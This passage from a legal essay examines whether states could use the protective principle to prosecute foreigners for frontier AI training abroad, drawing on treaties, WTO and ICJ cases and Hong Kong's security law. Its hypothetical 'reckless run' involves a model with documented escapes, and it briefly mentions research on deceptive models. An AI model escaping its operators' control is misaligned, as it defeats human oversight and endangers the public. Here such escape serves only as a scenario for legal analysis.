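The company's chief executive, its engineers and its cloud provider have no comparable tie to the claiming state. They have never lived there, served it or asked for its help. In *Joyce v Director of Public Prosecutions*, Lord Jowitt reasoned that a passport holder claims continued protection and pledges continued fidelity in return. Nobody at the company has made such a claim or pledge. The claiming state can correctly answer that allegiance is part of the definition of treason, not a general condition of protective jurisdiction. Pizzarusso owed the United States no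 allegiance when she lied to its consul, but she had at least chosen to deal with the American government.

When defendants have no tie to the prosecuting state, fairness depends on what each person knew and controlled. The chief executive is the least sympathetic defendant because he or she has lawyers, a copy of the warning and the power to cancel the training run. An engineer who maintains the software that moves data between chips may not know how large the run is or whether anyone has sought foreign approval. That engineer could lose their job for refusing to work, and the host state's regulator says the work is lawful.

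The cloud provider rents out chips that customers also use for weather forecasts and drug research, and it may not see what a customer is computing. Colangelo discusses a similar problem with goods that have both civilian and nuclear uses. Punishing every supplier because a buyer far down the chain built a weapon would be unfair and discourage useful trade. Colangelo would therefore require proof that the supplier intended to assist the crime. That rule would protect most engineers and cloud providers, but also a reckless chief executive who intended only to sell a good product. Requiring proof that the defendant knew of the specific danger would catch more of the people responsible.

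### A run that breaks the host's own law

If the host also requires a safety approval and the company hides the training run from the host's regulator, the company cannot invoke a guaranteed liberty, and its managers know they are acting unlawfully. A foreign prosecution would no longer contradict a decision by the host.

The claiming state has less need to act, however, because the host can prosecute. The Institute of International Law's 1883 resolution allowed a state to punish foreign threats to its security only if the local criminal law did not cover them. The 1931 version dropped that condition. Knowing that an act is illegal at home also gives only limited notice of the consequences elsewhere, since a manager who risks a fine from the host's regulator has not necessarily accepted the risk of ten years in a foreign prison.

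Article 10 of the Harvard draft offers a sensible way to handle this. It requires a state prosecuting an ordinary crime committed in another country to offer the accused to the local state first, and it caps the penalty at what local law allows. Article 7 imposes no such conditions, but the claiming state could adopt them voluntarily. It would then try the managers only if the host state declined to, which is the situation that worried Maier, and it would avoid the unfairness of punishing people who had obeyed their own law.

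### A run by the host government

If the host's defence ministry trains the model itself, the officials responsible may be immune from prosecution in the claiming state. International law gives officials immunity from foreign criminal courts for many acts they perform on behalf of their state, and Article 11 of the Harvard draft preserves such immunities. The claiming state might therefore have jurisdiction to prescribe but be unable to try the officials.

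Dickinson's main example began when British colonial forces crossed into American waters and destroyed the *Caroline*, a ship that was helping rebels in Canada. New York later arrested Alexander McLeod, a member of the colonial forces, and charged him with murder. Britain replied that the attack was a public act for which he could not be personally answerable, and that only the two governments could settle the matter. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, agreed. (New York tried McLeod anyway, and the jury acquitted him.)

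A government researcher who never left the host's territory has a better claim to immunity for official acts than McLeod, whom New York accused of killing on American soil. Dickinson also considered a German proposal to punish anyone who recruited Germans for foreign armies. The commentary says that applying it to a French officer recruiting for the Foreign Legion in France would undoubtedly violate international law. Immunity for official acts has limits, since captured spies can be prosecuted. But governments often disown their spies, while a host that openly runs a national AI project would probably acknowledge its researchers' work as its own.

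The claiming state's complaint would therefore be against the host state. The claiming state could protest, demand safeguards or argue that the host had breached its duty to prevent harm, but trying individual researchers would be the wrong way to resolve the dispute. This severely limits the protective principle, because the training run that a rival state fears most may be a military project.

Private companies working for a government are harder to classify. Dickinson would allow immunity where a state has "authorized or adopted" conduct as its public act. An ordinary safety permit should not be enough, since licensing a chemical plant does not make it a government operation. But Britain took responsibility for the *Caroline* attack before New York arrested McLeod, and a host state could likewise declare a company's training run to be a national project. That might protect the engineers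 from prosecution, but the host state would then be responsible for the run.

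## Who decides what threatens a state, and how the principle has been abused

A host state may adopt a training run as a national project while the claiming state calls the same run a threat to its survival. Each is describing its own interests, and the law can help settle their dispute only if someone may check those descriptions. Whether anyone may do so is unsettled. Governments have used the resulting freedom to punish people for sex in one case and for shouting or broadcasting in others.

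### The case for letting each state decide

Lawyers call a rule self-judging if the state relying on it may decide whether the rule's conditions are met, with little or no outside review. Many lawyers read the protective principle this way. Ryngaert thinks international law essentially leaves states to define national security for themselves. Lam Hing-chau and Qin Jing, two Chinese academics whom Resar quotes, argue that states are "entitled to determine the interests they regard as 'vital'".

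There is a sensible argument for letting each state decide what threatens it. Countries face different dangers. A low-lying island might reasonably regard rising seas as a threat to its existence even if its neighbours do not. Governments also hold intelligence that they cannot show to a foreign judge.

In a brief on climate change, the Asia Pacific Forum and the Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions found "little consensus" on how to define vital interests. They then argued that a Philippine commission could use the protective principle against major emitters, even if those companies did no business in the Philippines. Few people would call this an abuse, but people can stretch the principle as far for a good cause as for a bad one.

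On the opposing view, a state may decide what its interests are, but a court can examine whether the state's claim is honest and fits the rule. No international court appears to have set out such a test for the protective principle. The nearest guidance comes from treaties that let governments depart from their obligations in order to protect their security.

### Russia's transit bans

Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main treaty on trade in goods, lets a government take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must relate to nuclear materials or military supplies, or be taken during a war "or other emergency in international relations".

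In 2016, Ukraine complained to the World Trade Organization that Russia was blocking its trade with Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Ukrainian lorries and trains had to detour through Belarus, and some goods could not cross Russia without special permission. Russia invoked Article XXI and argued that no panel could review its decision.

The WTO panel in *Russia: Traffic in Transit* (2019) disagreed. The treaty lists particular situations to limit governments' discretion, and the list would not do so if each government could also decide whether one of those situations existed. So the panel decided for itself that there was an emergency, partly because the UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict between Russia and Ukraine.

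The panel gave governments more freedom to define their essential security interests, which it described as those relating to "the quintessential functions of the state", such as protecting its people from external threats and keeping order at home. A government can generally define these interests for itself, but it must do so in good faith and cannot relabel a trade interest as a security interest. It must also explain the interest well enough to show that it is genuine, and must give more detail the further the situation is from armed conflict. Finally, the measure must be a plausible way to protect that interest. If it is, the government alone decides whether the measure is necessary.

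Russia passed this test with little effort. It never stated its interests outright, and it described the emergency partly through a "hypothetical question" about unrest in a neighbouring country. The panel found this "minimally satisfactory" because the conflict was so obvious. Ukraine argued that Russia was retaliating against it for its trade agreement with the European Union. The panel accepted that the 2016 restrictions were a direct response to that agreement, but thought this was only part of the explanation. *Separating the Political from the Economic*, an economic analysis, finds "obvious economic motivations" for the restrictions and questions whether the security claim was plausible.

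The United States objected to any test. It told the panel that the dispute was "non-justiciable", meaning no tribunal could decide it, because there are no legal criteria for judging what a government considers essential to its security. When WTO members adopted the ruling, an American diplomat called it "unpersuasive", according to the Washington Examiner's *US objects to WTO ruling limiting national security justification for tariffs*. A law review article, *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*, argues that neither the treaty's text nor its negotiating history supports the American position.

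The United States' *US Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) asks WTO members to settle the matter through an "authoritative interpretation". Under the wording in IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026), each government would decide whether its action was necessary and whether an emergency existed. A panel would only note that the government had invoked the exception.

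Trade law doesn't govern criminal jurisdiction, but the panel's test would be easy to adapt to AI. The claiming state could easily name its interest as protecting its people from a catastrophe that might kill a tenth of them. In peacetime, it would have to explain in some detail how a training run could lead to that result. A ban on large foreign runs would then probably count as a plausible way to protect that interest, unless the law exempted the state's own companies, which would suggest that the state was presenting a trade interest as a security interest. The test is good for exposing pretexts, but it can't distinguish a well-founded fear from a sincere mistake, and much of the disagreement about AI risk is sincere.

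### Nicaragua and Djibouti

The International Court of Justice applied a stricter standard in its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment. A 1956 commercial treaty between the United States and Nicaragua allowed measures "necessary" to protect a party's essential security interests. The court noted that the treaty lacked the trade agreement's phrase "which it considers", and concluded that the United States was not the sole judge of what was necessary.

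They then found nothing to show how Nicaragua's policies had become a threat to US security by May 1985, when the United States declared that they were and imposed a trade embargo. The United States had already been criticising the same policies for four years. A state claiming jurisdiction over AI risk could have a similar problem if it tolerated frontier training while its own companies led the field and called it a threat only when a foreign company overtook them.

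*Djibouti v. France* (2008) involved wording much closer to the trade agreement's. Djibouti wanted the French investigation file on the death of Bernard Borrel, a French judge found dead in Djibouti in 1995. The treaty between the two countries let France refuse if it considered that handing over the file was likely to harm its security or other essential interests. The court accepted that this gave France very wide discretion but held that France had to use it in good faith. The French investigating judge had refused because the file contained intelligence documents, and the court found that the treaty allowed this reason. But it also found that France had broken the treaty by failing to tell Djibouti the reason.

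The protective principle is customary law, so it has no agreed text that could contain a phrase like "which it considers". Section 412 of the Restatement contains nothing similar. Under the reasoning in *Nicaragua*, a court should therefore decide for itself whether a training run threatens the claiming state's security, perhaps with some deference to that state's assessment. This is an inference, but it has better support than the view that the state's assessment is final.

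However, courts will rarely be able to apply it. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The claiming state will usually be the first to judge its own claim, and an engineer could spend years in prison before any outside body reviewed the case.

### Convictions for a shout, an affair and a broadcast

Resar cites an 1890 case in which a German court convicted a Frenchman of sedition for shouting "Vive la France" on French soil, partly because the shout could be "heard" in Germany.

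During the Second World War, a court in Nazi Germany convicted a non-German Jewish man for having sex with a German woman in Czechoslovakia. The court considered this a threat to the "racial purity of the German nation". Some years later, Czechoslovakia convicted an American for promoting democratic values in broadcasts on Radio Free Europe, an American-funded station. Because the protective principle does not require an effect within the state's territory, prosecutors would not have had to prove that anyone in Czechoslovakia could hear the programmes.

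If each state defines its own vital interests without review, it is hard to say what was wrong with these cases as exercises of jurisdiction. A good-faith test might not have helped, since the Nazi judges may have believed what they wrote. To rule that racial purity is not a security interest, a court would need an independent standard, such as the WTO panel's reference to the basic functions of a state.

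Governments have also used the principle on behalf of their allies. Communist states claimed jurisdiction over offences against one another's security. In 1958, Bavaria's highest court upheld the conviction of someone who, while abroad, had revealed secrets about allied forces in West Germany. A group of countries worried about AI could likewise treat a threat to one member as a threat to all.

The case closest to that of an AI engineer is from 2016, when the United States arrested a Turkish national on holiday in Florida for his part in a business deal with Iran. According to Resar, the man had done the business in Turkey and complied with Turkish law. She presents the arrest as an example of the United States enforcing its sanctions against third parties, a practice it has defended under the protective principle.

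### Article 38 of Hong Kong's National Security Law

China's legislature adopted the National Security Law for Hong Kong on 30 June 2020, a year after mass protests there. The law punishes secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces, with sentences of up to life in prison. In the official English text published by the Hong Kong Department of Justice, Article 38 extends the law to offences "committed against" the Hong Kong region from outside it by people who are not permanent residents.

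Critics often leave out the words "committed against" when they quote Article 38. With those words, it resembles Article 7 of the Harvard draft but lacks the liberty proviso. Its breadth comes mostly from the offences it covers, such as using unlawful means to provoke hatred of the government among Hong Kong residents in a way likely to have serious consequences.

The law also leaves the government to decide much of what counts as a threat to national security. The Standing Committee of China's legislature can interpret the law. Under Article 47, the Chief Executive of Hong Kong can certify that an act involves national security, and the certificate binds the courts. The Chief Executive also chooses which judges may hear national security cases. Hong Kong's courts have held that this does not compromise their independence, because the judiciary still decides which of those judges hears each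 case.

Officials invoke the protective principle to defend Article 38, which they say preserves "national sovereignty, unity and territorial integrity". The Hong Kong government has called such jurisdiction the inherent right of a sovereign state and accused its critics of double standards. Supporters add that the principle applies even if the act had no effect in Hong Kong and was not a crime where it took place.

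Much of the supporters' argument is legally sound. The Harvard draft expressly protects territorial integrity, and their two points agree with the older protective laws and the American visa cases. A foreigner who armed a violent uprising in Hong Kong would come within the principle under almost any reading of it. *Extraterritoriality's Empire* (Criddle, 2024) is critical of the law but accepts that Chinese officials may sincerely believe international law allows it. In their view, foreign agitation leads to demonstrations that encourage vandalism, disrupt business and weaken the state's authority. The paper also notes that critics had attacked the law for violating the rights to free expression and assembly, but had not challenged its reach abroad as a breach of international law.

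The authorities' use of the law is harder to defend. On 31 July 2020, Samuel Chu, an American citizen who ran a Washington advocacy group for Hong Kong's autonomy, learned in Los Angeles of a warrant for his arrest. He had not been to Hong Kong since 2019 and was not sure how he had broken the law. Article 39 limits the law to acts committed after it took effect, so any offence must have happened outside Hong Kong within a single month.

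Writers also cite the case of Yuen Ching-ting, but it is weak evidence about Article 38. A Hong Kong court jailed Yuen, a student, for two months in 2023 over pro-democracy posts she had made in Japan. She was charged with sedition, an offence that predates Article 38, and her lawyer did not contest jurisdiction. The nationality principle would have supported jurisdiction anyway, because she was a Hong Kong citizen.

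The court's reasoning is more troubling. It accepted that Yuen had few followers and that her posts had attracted little attention, but it refused her a lighter sentence because the posts might "subtly incite" people who could turn to separatism in future. Prosecuting a training run would likewise mean punishing an act that has hurt nobody because of what others might later do as a result. A training run could be far more dangerous than a student's posts, but a prosecutor would need evidence about the run to show that.

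Hong Kong's second security law, which took effect in March 2024, added offences such as external interference, according to the UK Home Office's *Country policy and information note* (2025). In July 2025, Hong Kong police announced warrants for 19 people abroad whom they linked to an unofficial "Hong Kong Parliament", and offered rewards for information. Many of the activists Hong Kong wants are former residents, and Article 37 may cover them as permanent residents. In February 2026, a court convicted the father of Anna Kwok, a wanted activist who is in the United States, of trying to deal with her funds. A government that cannot arrest people abroad can therefore still put pressure on them through their money and relatives.

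### The objection from self-determination

Criddle argues that laws like Article 38 violate a people's right to self-determination, which includes the right to choose the laws that govern it. A state may regulate its own citizens abroad if it gives them full political rights. It may also apply rules to foreigners if their own people have accepted those rules, for example in a treaty. But imposing other rules on foreigners is a form of foreign rule, even if the state has a recognised basis for jurisdiction. On this view, Article 38 is unlawful because it pressures people in other countries to censor themselves when their own law protects what they say.

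Criddle applies the same standard to the United States. American law forbids "material support" for terrorist organisations, a term broad enough to cover giving a meal to a relative who belongs to one. Most of the foreigners prosecuted under this law had done things that were also crimes under international law, such as helping to take hostages. Criddle still objects to the law because its wording covers so much conduct that is lawful elsewhere.

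A unilateral ban on foreign AI training would fail this test. No treaty forbids such training, and the people of the host state have had no say in the claiming state's law. Criddle already cites the European Union's AI legislation as an example of a law that constrains companies abroad.

The claiming state's best reply is that its own people also have a right to self-determination, which a foreign company could end by killing them. Criddle answers that states have other powerful ways to deal with cross-border threats, so there is little reason to think unilateral laws are strictly necessary. That may not be true of AI if the host state refuses to act. Criddle's argument is also a proposal to change how lawyers think about jurisdiction, and few international lawyers currently dispute that states have broad power to make laws that apply abroad. The argument is a good reason to prefer a treaty,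 but it is not yet an established rule that would defeat the state's claim.

### How a government could misuse an AI clause

A government could use an AI clause to slow down foreign competitors without saying anything false about safety. Suppose its regulator approves domestic training runs in a week but takes 180 days to approve foreign ones. The training run in this report's example takes about 29 days to reach the threshold, so a foreign company would wait longer than six such runs would take. Bad faith would be hard to prove, because a regulator can nearly always think of another test to request.

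Open publication would be another target. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. A government may have real security reasons to object, since users can remove a model's safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. But a broad ban on "making dangerous models available" could also cover the website that hosts the files or a university that publishes a training method. A government whose companies charge for access to their models would have a commercial reason to prosecute people who release theirs for free.

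The clause could also reach people who have never trained a large model. Safety researchers look for ways around a model's safeguards and publish what they find, and some train small models to deceive so that they can study the behaviour. If a researcher exposed a flaw in a government's military AI, or a journalist reported on a secret project, the government could call the publication a threat to national security. As Chu's case shows, a government can make such people afraid to travel without winning a trial.

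### Reciprocity

A state that claims a power under customary law cannot easily deny the same power to others. This matters most to the United States, because leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are American.

If Congress made it a crime to train a frontier model abroad without American approval, China could pass an identical law requiring Chinese approval. American companies would then have to submit their plans to Beijing or commit a crime each time they trained a frontier model. Their engineers would risk arrest if they visited China or any country willing to extradite them there. The United States would no doubt call the Chinese law a pretext, but it has itself told the WTO that no tribunal may review a government's security claims. American lawyers could correctly answer that this argument depended on the wording of a trade treaty, but that answer would persuade few foreign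 governments.

China has already borrowed from American practice. Resar counts at least twelve Chinese statutes that apply abroad under the protective principle, most of them enacted since 2019. She quotes two scholars, Zhengxin Huo and Man Yip, who describe China as "tracing the steps of the USA" while protesting American laws. Chinese officials have told other WTO members that the foreign reach of China's Data Security Law rests on the "internationally accepted principle of protective jurisdiction".

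This also limits the argument from reciprocity. China has built its system without waiting for an American AI law, so it might not hold back even if the United States did. But an American law would make it harder for other countries to reject a Chinese one. Some governments have already supported the Hong Kong law in legal terms, and an American precedent would give them another reason to cooperate.

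A smaller country with no frontier developers has less to fear if other states copy its AI law, although they might pass similar laws aimed at its virologists or chemists. The United States has the most to lose, and it needs the protective principle least because it can regulate the leading companies on its own territory.

### Drafting limits

A legislature that wanted the power anyway could reduce these dangers. The most useful step would be to define the threat by its result, such as the deaths of many residents or the lasting loss of the government's ability to function. Harm to market share, national prestige or public confidence in the government would then not count. Prosecutors should also have to prove that the defendant was reckless.

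The same threshold, safety tests and deadlines should apply to domestic companies. This would make the law much harder to use against competitors, and the government would bear some of the burden of an excessive rule. The law should exempt research papers, criticism, journalism and good-faith safety testing. If the legislature wants to restrict the publication of weights, it should create a separate offence that requires proof of a specific, grave danger from the model.

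An independent judge should examine the evidence of danger before the government issues a warrant or freezes anyone's assets. Requiring a senior official's consent to prosecute would not be enough, because police might still be able to arrest a suspect without it, as they can under Article 41 of Hong Kong's law. At trial, the court should decide whether the danger existed, and a government certificate should not bind it. The claiming state could also offer to let the International Court of Justice settle any dispute with the host state.

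A threshold based on computing power becomes outdated quickly, so the law should expire after two or three years unless the legislature renews it.

The definition based on mass death would have excluded the shout, the broadcast and the student's posts. No drafting would have restrained the Nazi court, and careful limits in one country's law cannot stop another country from passing a worse law. But they would make the first law a poor precedent for the second. A judge deciding whether to extradite an AI critic could compare the two and see that the first never covered criticism.

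## Tests proposed to limit the principle, applied to AI training

A legislature that drafts its statute carefully limits only its own state's use of the protective principle. Scholars have therefore proposed limits that would apply to every state. The four main proposals are a closed list of offences, a weighing of the interests of the states involved, a standard borrowed from the law of necessity and self-defence, and a two-part test that Resar published in 2025. None of them binds states today as a limit on the principle.

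Three versions of the training run show how the proposals differ. In the permitted run, the company has its own government's approval and takes reasonable care. In the reckless run, the managers put a half-trained model on the live internet despite its documented escapes. The attack run is meant to disable the claiming state's air defences.

### A closed list of offences

The simplest limit would let a state use the principle only for offences on an agreed list, such as espionage, counterfeiting and lying to consuls. Existing texts only approximate such a list. Both Restatements list offences only as examples, though the 1987 version, according to the American Society of International Law, confined even security offences to "a limited class".

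A closed list of the traditional offences would exclude both the permitted run and the reckless run, but would probably include the attack run as terrorism or sabotage. An engineer could read the list before taking a job, which is an advantage over the other proposals.

Resar objects that the name of an offence reveals little about what a government will punish under it. China's Counterespionage Law, amended in 2023, covers buying documents "related to" national security, even if they are not secret. Some years before that amendment, Chinese police arrested Kai Li, an American businessman, at a Shanghai airport on espionage charges, although the available evidence suggests that he had no access to classified material. A legislature that wanted AI companies prosecuted could likewise get around the list by defining unapproved training as "preparing an act of terrorism".

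A list also contains no standard for additions. If most governments came to think that some training runs belonged on it, they would need one of the other tests to justify adding those runs but not hostile journalism.

### Weighing the states' interests

Under section 403 of the Restatement (Third), published in 1987, a state with any recognised basis for jurisdiction still could not exercise it when doing so would be unreasonable. The relevant factors included where the activity took place, who carried it out, how important the regulation was to the state, whether other states regulated the same thing, what the people involved could justifiably expect, and how likely the regulation was to conflict with another state's law. If two states could both reasonably regulate and their laws conflicted, the state with the clearly weaker interest was supposed to defer.

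In the permitted run, nearly all of these factors favour the host state. The company is its national, the computers are on its soil, and the staff expect its law to apply. Only the importance of preventing a catastrophe favours the claiming state, but that may be enough. If the run has a 1% chance of killing five million people, a judge could find that this outweighs everything else, but probably would not if the chance were 0.01%. So when the parties disagree about the probability, the test cannot settle the dispute on its own.

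Jurisdiction over the reckless run is easier to justify and would probably be reasonable. A host country has little legitimate interest in letting a company connect to the internet a model that has a record of escaping, and the managers can't justifiably expect other countries to accept it. Jurisdiction over the attack run would plainly be reasonable.

Courts have not adopted the reasonableness test widely enough to make it customary law. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, traces it to American competition cases, in which judges tried to stop the effects doctrine from causing disputes with foreign governments. The Restatement (Fourth) treats reasonableness only as a way to interpret American statutes, because its drafters found that state practice does not support case-by-case balancing as a rule of international law. Ryngaert had hoped that section 403 would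 encourage such practice but agrees that it did not. He found only two supporting decisions, one German (1982) and one American (2004). In 1988, the European Court of Justice declined to balance interests.

The American version is also more favourable to the regulating state. Interference with another country can count as reasonable if it advances a legitimate American interest, even when the foreign interests are stronger. A law against dangerous foreign training would pass that test almost automatically.

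The main objection to balancing is that the claiming state's own judges would usually do it. In 1993, the US Supreme Court applied American competition law to British reinsurers that Britain already regulated, and found no conflict between the two countries' laws. British law allowed what the reinsurers had done but did not require it, so they could have obeyed both. By that reasoning, another state's permit to train an AI model would create no conflict either. Ryngaert argues that reasonableness may still bind states through general principles such as proportionality and the prohibition on abusing rights. Those principles might defeat a pretextual AI law, but they don't settle how much weight a judge should give a state's sincere fear of catastrophe.

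### Necessity and a peril that may never arrive

Article 25 of the *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) allows a state to plead necessity as an excuse for breaching an international obligation only if its act is "the only way" to safeguard an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril". The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the state owed that obligation or of the international community as a whole. A state that contributed to the emergency cannot use the plea.

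In 2014, the lawyer Noah Bialostozky proposed treating protective jurisdiction in a similar way, or by analogy with self-defence. According to Resar, the proposal would let a state apply its law to foreigners abroad only if it faced a grave and imminent threat and its response was proportionate.

The International Court of Justice's 1997 *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* judgment shows how demanding this standard could be. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed by treaty in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube, at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. Hungary suspended its share of the work in 1989 and later abandoned it because it feared for the river's wildlife and Budapest's drinking water. It pleaded a "state of ecological necessity". The Court readily accepted that Hungary's environment was an essential interest but rejected the plea.

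Hungary had repeatedly asked for new scientific studies because it was uncertain what the dams would do. The court held that uncertainty, however serious, could not by itself establish a peril. "Imminence" meant immediacy or proximity and went "far beyond the concept of 'possibility'". A long-term peril could be imminent, but only if it was already known to be "certain and inevitable". Hungary could also have responded in other ways, by regularly tipping gravel into the river below the dam and purifying river water for Budapest. The higher cost of purification did not change the result. The court added that a state pleading necessity is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions.

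On this standard, an AI catastrophe with a probability of 1% or even 12% is not an imminent long-term peril. The claiming state would also have to be careful about citing scientists who call for more research on loss of control, since Hungary's requests for more studies did not help its case.

The claiming state still has an argument under the judgment when the peril is close in time. The court said that the word "peril" evokes risk, which distinguishes it from damage, and it set no minimum probability for a danger close at hand. In its commentary on the 2001 articles, the International Law Commission accepted some uncertainty about the future if the evidence available at the time clearly establishes the peril. A well-documented 1% risk might therefore qualify if the model could cause the catastrophe next week.

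### What "imminent" means during a training run

Suppose a training run lasts 100 days and carries a 1% chance of a sudden catastrophe, spread evenly. On any given day, the chance is about one in ten thousand. If "imminent" means "about to happen", the danger is not imminent until the model is escaping. A state that had to wait until then to exercise jurisdiction might be too late to prevent the harm.

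Some lawyers instead connect imminence to the last chance to act. The Chatham House Principles on self-defence, quoted in the legal journal JUSTICE, treat imminence as an aspect of necessity, and the test is whether any time remains for measures short of force. *Self-Defense Without Imminence* (2019) argues for dropping the imminence requirement, because the requirement forbids people to defend themselves when acting early is their only defence. The article deals mainly with domestic law, but its reasoning also fits a danger that gives no warning.

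On this reading, the danger from the reckless run could be imminent before anything has gone wrong on the internet. The claiming state would still have to show that nothing milder would work. If the host is willing to inspect the run or force the company to disconnect the model, a foreign prosecution isn't the only way to reduce the danger. If the host knows about the escapes and refuses to act, the claim is arguable. A claim over the permitted run fails because the company is already taking reasonable care and the host can impose further conditions. A claiming state whose own companies are racing to build similar models would also have to explain why it had not contributed to the danger.

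American politicians and companies have had a similar argument about domestic law. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave lawmakers a draft bill that would have limited government action to "imminent, catastrophic risks". *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates thought the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company agreed to revise it. Requiring imminence protects developers from government action based on speculative fears, but it also delays action against dangers that develop quickly.

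The self-defence version of Bialostozky's proposal would be narrower still if it adopted every condition of self-defence. *Modern Self-Defense*, by Aragón Cardiel, Davis and Macherel, describes the conventional view that self-defence doesn't cover non-military threats, because they are not "armed attacks". On that view, an accident at a private company would not qualify, but the attack run might if the attack were close and serious enough.

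The most serious problem with either version is that emergency rules fit criminal law poorly. A legislature passes a statute in advance, often when no particular training run is an imminent danger. By the time of a trial, the catastrophe has either happened or not. An engineer working on a run also can't easily tell whether it poses a grave and imminent threat to a distant country.

Necessity is also an excuse for unlawful conduct, whereas the protective principle gives a state a right to legislate. The International Court of Justice noted that Hungary's plea of necessity implied that its conduct would otherwise have been unlawful, and Hungary accepted that it would still owe its partner compensation. If Bialostozky's conditions applied strictly, they would rule out much of the protective principle's settled use. For example, a state could not prosecute a foreigner who forged a single passport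 abroad, since one false passport rarely creates a grave and imminent danger.

Resar adds that "imminent" and "grave" are about as easy to manipulate as "essential interests". Governments have already stretched the idea of an imminent attack to deal with terrorism, and the Chinese government has compared its laws on foreign conduct with self-defence.

### Resar's two-part test

Resar would require a state claiming jurisdiction to show that the conduct is connected to the state's essential interests and that the accused is connected to the state.

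To assess the conduct, a court would look mainly at whether most states, or at least many, criminalise it, define it similarly and apply the prohibition abroad. Resar adapts this approach from trade law, where a panel once reasoned that Austria could manage without import controls on penicillin because other countries did. If there is no widespread practice, the court should presume that the state has no jurisdiction.

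That presumption is not absolute, because states may face a new threat before any practice exists. Resar gives an emerging cyber threat as an example. The state could then rely instead on an open process of negotiation that takes other governments' views into account, a close analogy with something states already punish abroad, or proof of effects on its own territory.

### State practice in 2026

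No state appears to make it a crime for foreigners to train a frontier model abroad on the ground that the training threatens the state's security. The closest laws and bills regulate developers in other ways.

Three proposals are before the US Congress. The FRONTIER Act, as its sponsors proposed it in July, would require developers to manage catastrophic risks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act would add civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. All three would create a regulator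 in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). None of these accounts mentions making it a crime to train a model abroad.

Campaigners have asked for stronger rules, but mainly for American companies. In September, after that summer's incidents, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders. They complained that companies had not been fully open about loss of control with unreleased models, and asked for binding standards and mandatory independent audits.

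If Congress passed one of these bills without saying whether it applied abroad, American courts would normally assume that it did not. Ryngaert says the Supreme Court has applied this presumption against extraterritoriality increasingly often in recent decades. A foreign company that released its model in the United States might still be covered, because the release would take place there. If Congress clearly chose to regulate training abroad, American courts would have to apply the statute even if it violated international law, and the United States would be responsible to other countries for the violation.

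The European Union's AI Act covers foreign developers that place general-purpose models on the European market, even if they train those models elsewhere, and it backs its rules for such models with fines. But a developer can avoid those duties by staying out of the market. The company in the running example has already done so, because it has no customers in the claiming state.

This record fails Resar's main requirement by a wide margin. States don't generally criminalise frontier training at home, let alone when it happens abroad. It is less clear what this shows about the danger. Other governments may have judged the risk too small for a criminal law, or they may have been slow to notice it or hoped someone else would deal with it.

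Reliance on practice also makes it very hard for any state to go first, because the first state, unlike later ones, would have no earlier law to cite. And twenty governments could create the practice they needed by copying a bad law from one another. Resar's substitutes make it less difficult to go first. They would give the claiming state a good reason to draft its law with other governments, including the host, before enforcing it against anyone. A statute that it wrote alone would gain nothing from that provision, and the permitted run has had no effects on its territory, so the state would have to rely on analogy.

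### The analogy with nuclear smuggling

The closest analogy to AI training may be smuggling "dual-use" nuclear goods, which have both civilian and weapons uses. A high-strength metal tube can go into ordinary machinery or into a centrifuge that enriches uranium for a bomb. Most sales are harmless, and a disaster happens only if other people later build and use a weapon. Specialised chips and AI models have a similar range of uses. In both cases, a government that waits for the last step may be too late to prevent the disaster.

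The intent requirement that Colangelo favours for suppliers already exists in domestic and international law. The imagined AI statute has no such requirement.

A nuclear smuggler breaks the law, whereas a company doing licensed AI training has its government's approval. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires states to control sensitive nuclear goods, so a foreign prosecution for smuggling usually supports a policy the local government is supposed to share. Prosecuting the company for licensed training would contradict its government's policy.

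The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly the amount from which someone could make a nuclear device. But nobody can name an equivalent amount of computation for AI, because some training runs are much more efficient than others.

Training a model with the home state's permission also resembles enriching uranium in a licensed plant more than it resembles smuggling. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises a right to develop peaceful nuclear energy. States that fear another country's enrichment programme rely mostly on inspections, sanctions and diplomacy, and have no general practice of prosecuting the engineers who run the plant. The nuclear precedent, followed closely, therefore counts against jurisdiction over a training run that the home state permits.

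The analogy to nuclear smuggling better supports jurisdiction over a different offence. Suppose someone steals the weights of a finished model and sells them to a group planning an attack on the claiming state. The seller has broken the law where he or she lives, the weights have crossed a border, and the seller's knowledge of the buyer's plan supplies the criminal intent. The state could make a strong argument for jurisdiction over that sale.

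Even then, Colangelo would not treat the resemblance as proof of existing law. Writing about universal jurisdiction, he says that analogies can show that a crime would be an appropriate subject for it, but that the law "either exists or it doesn't". Resar gives analogy a larger role, citing the *Lotus* court's search for closely analogous precedents. The difference matters in court because a defendant can fairly object if a judge recognises an analogy for the first time in their case.

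### A link between the company and the claiming state

Resar's remaining requirement is that the accused have a sufficient link with the claiming state. A person might have such a link by living there, doing substantial business there, serving in its armed forces, or doing something with substantial and foreseeable effects there. Resar takes some of these factors from the *Nottebohm* case of 1955, in which the International Court of Justice looked beyond Friedrich Nottebohm's Liechtenstein citizenship to where he had lived and worked.

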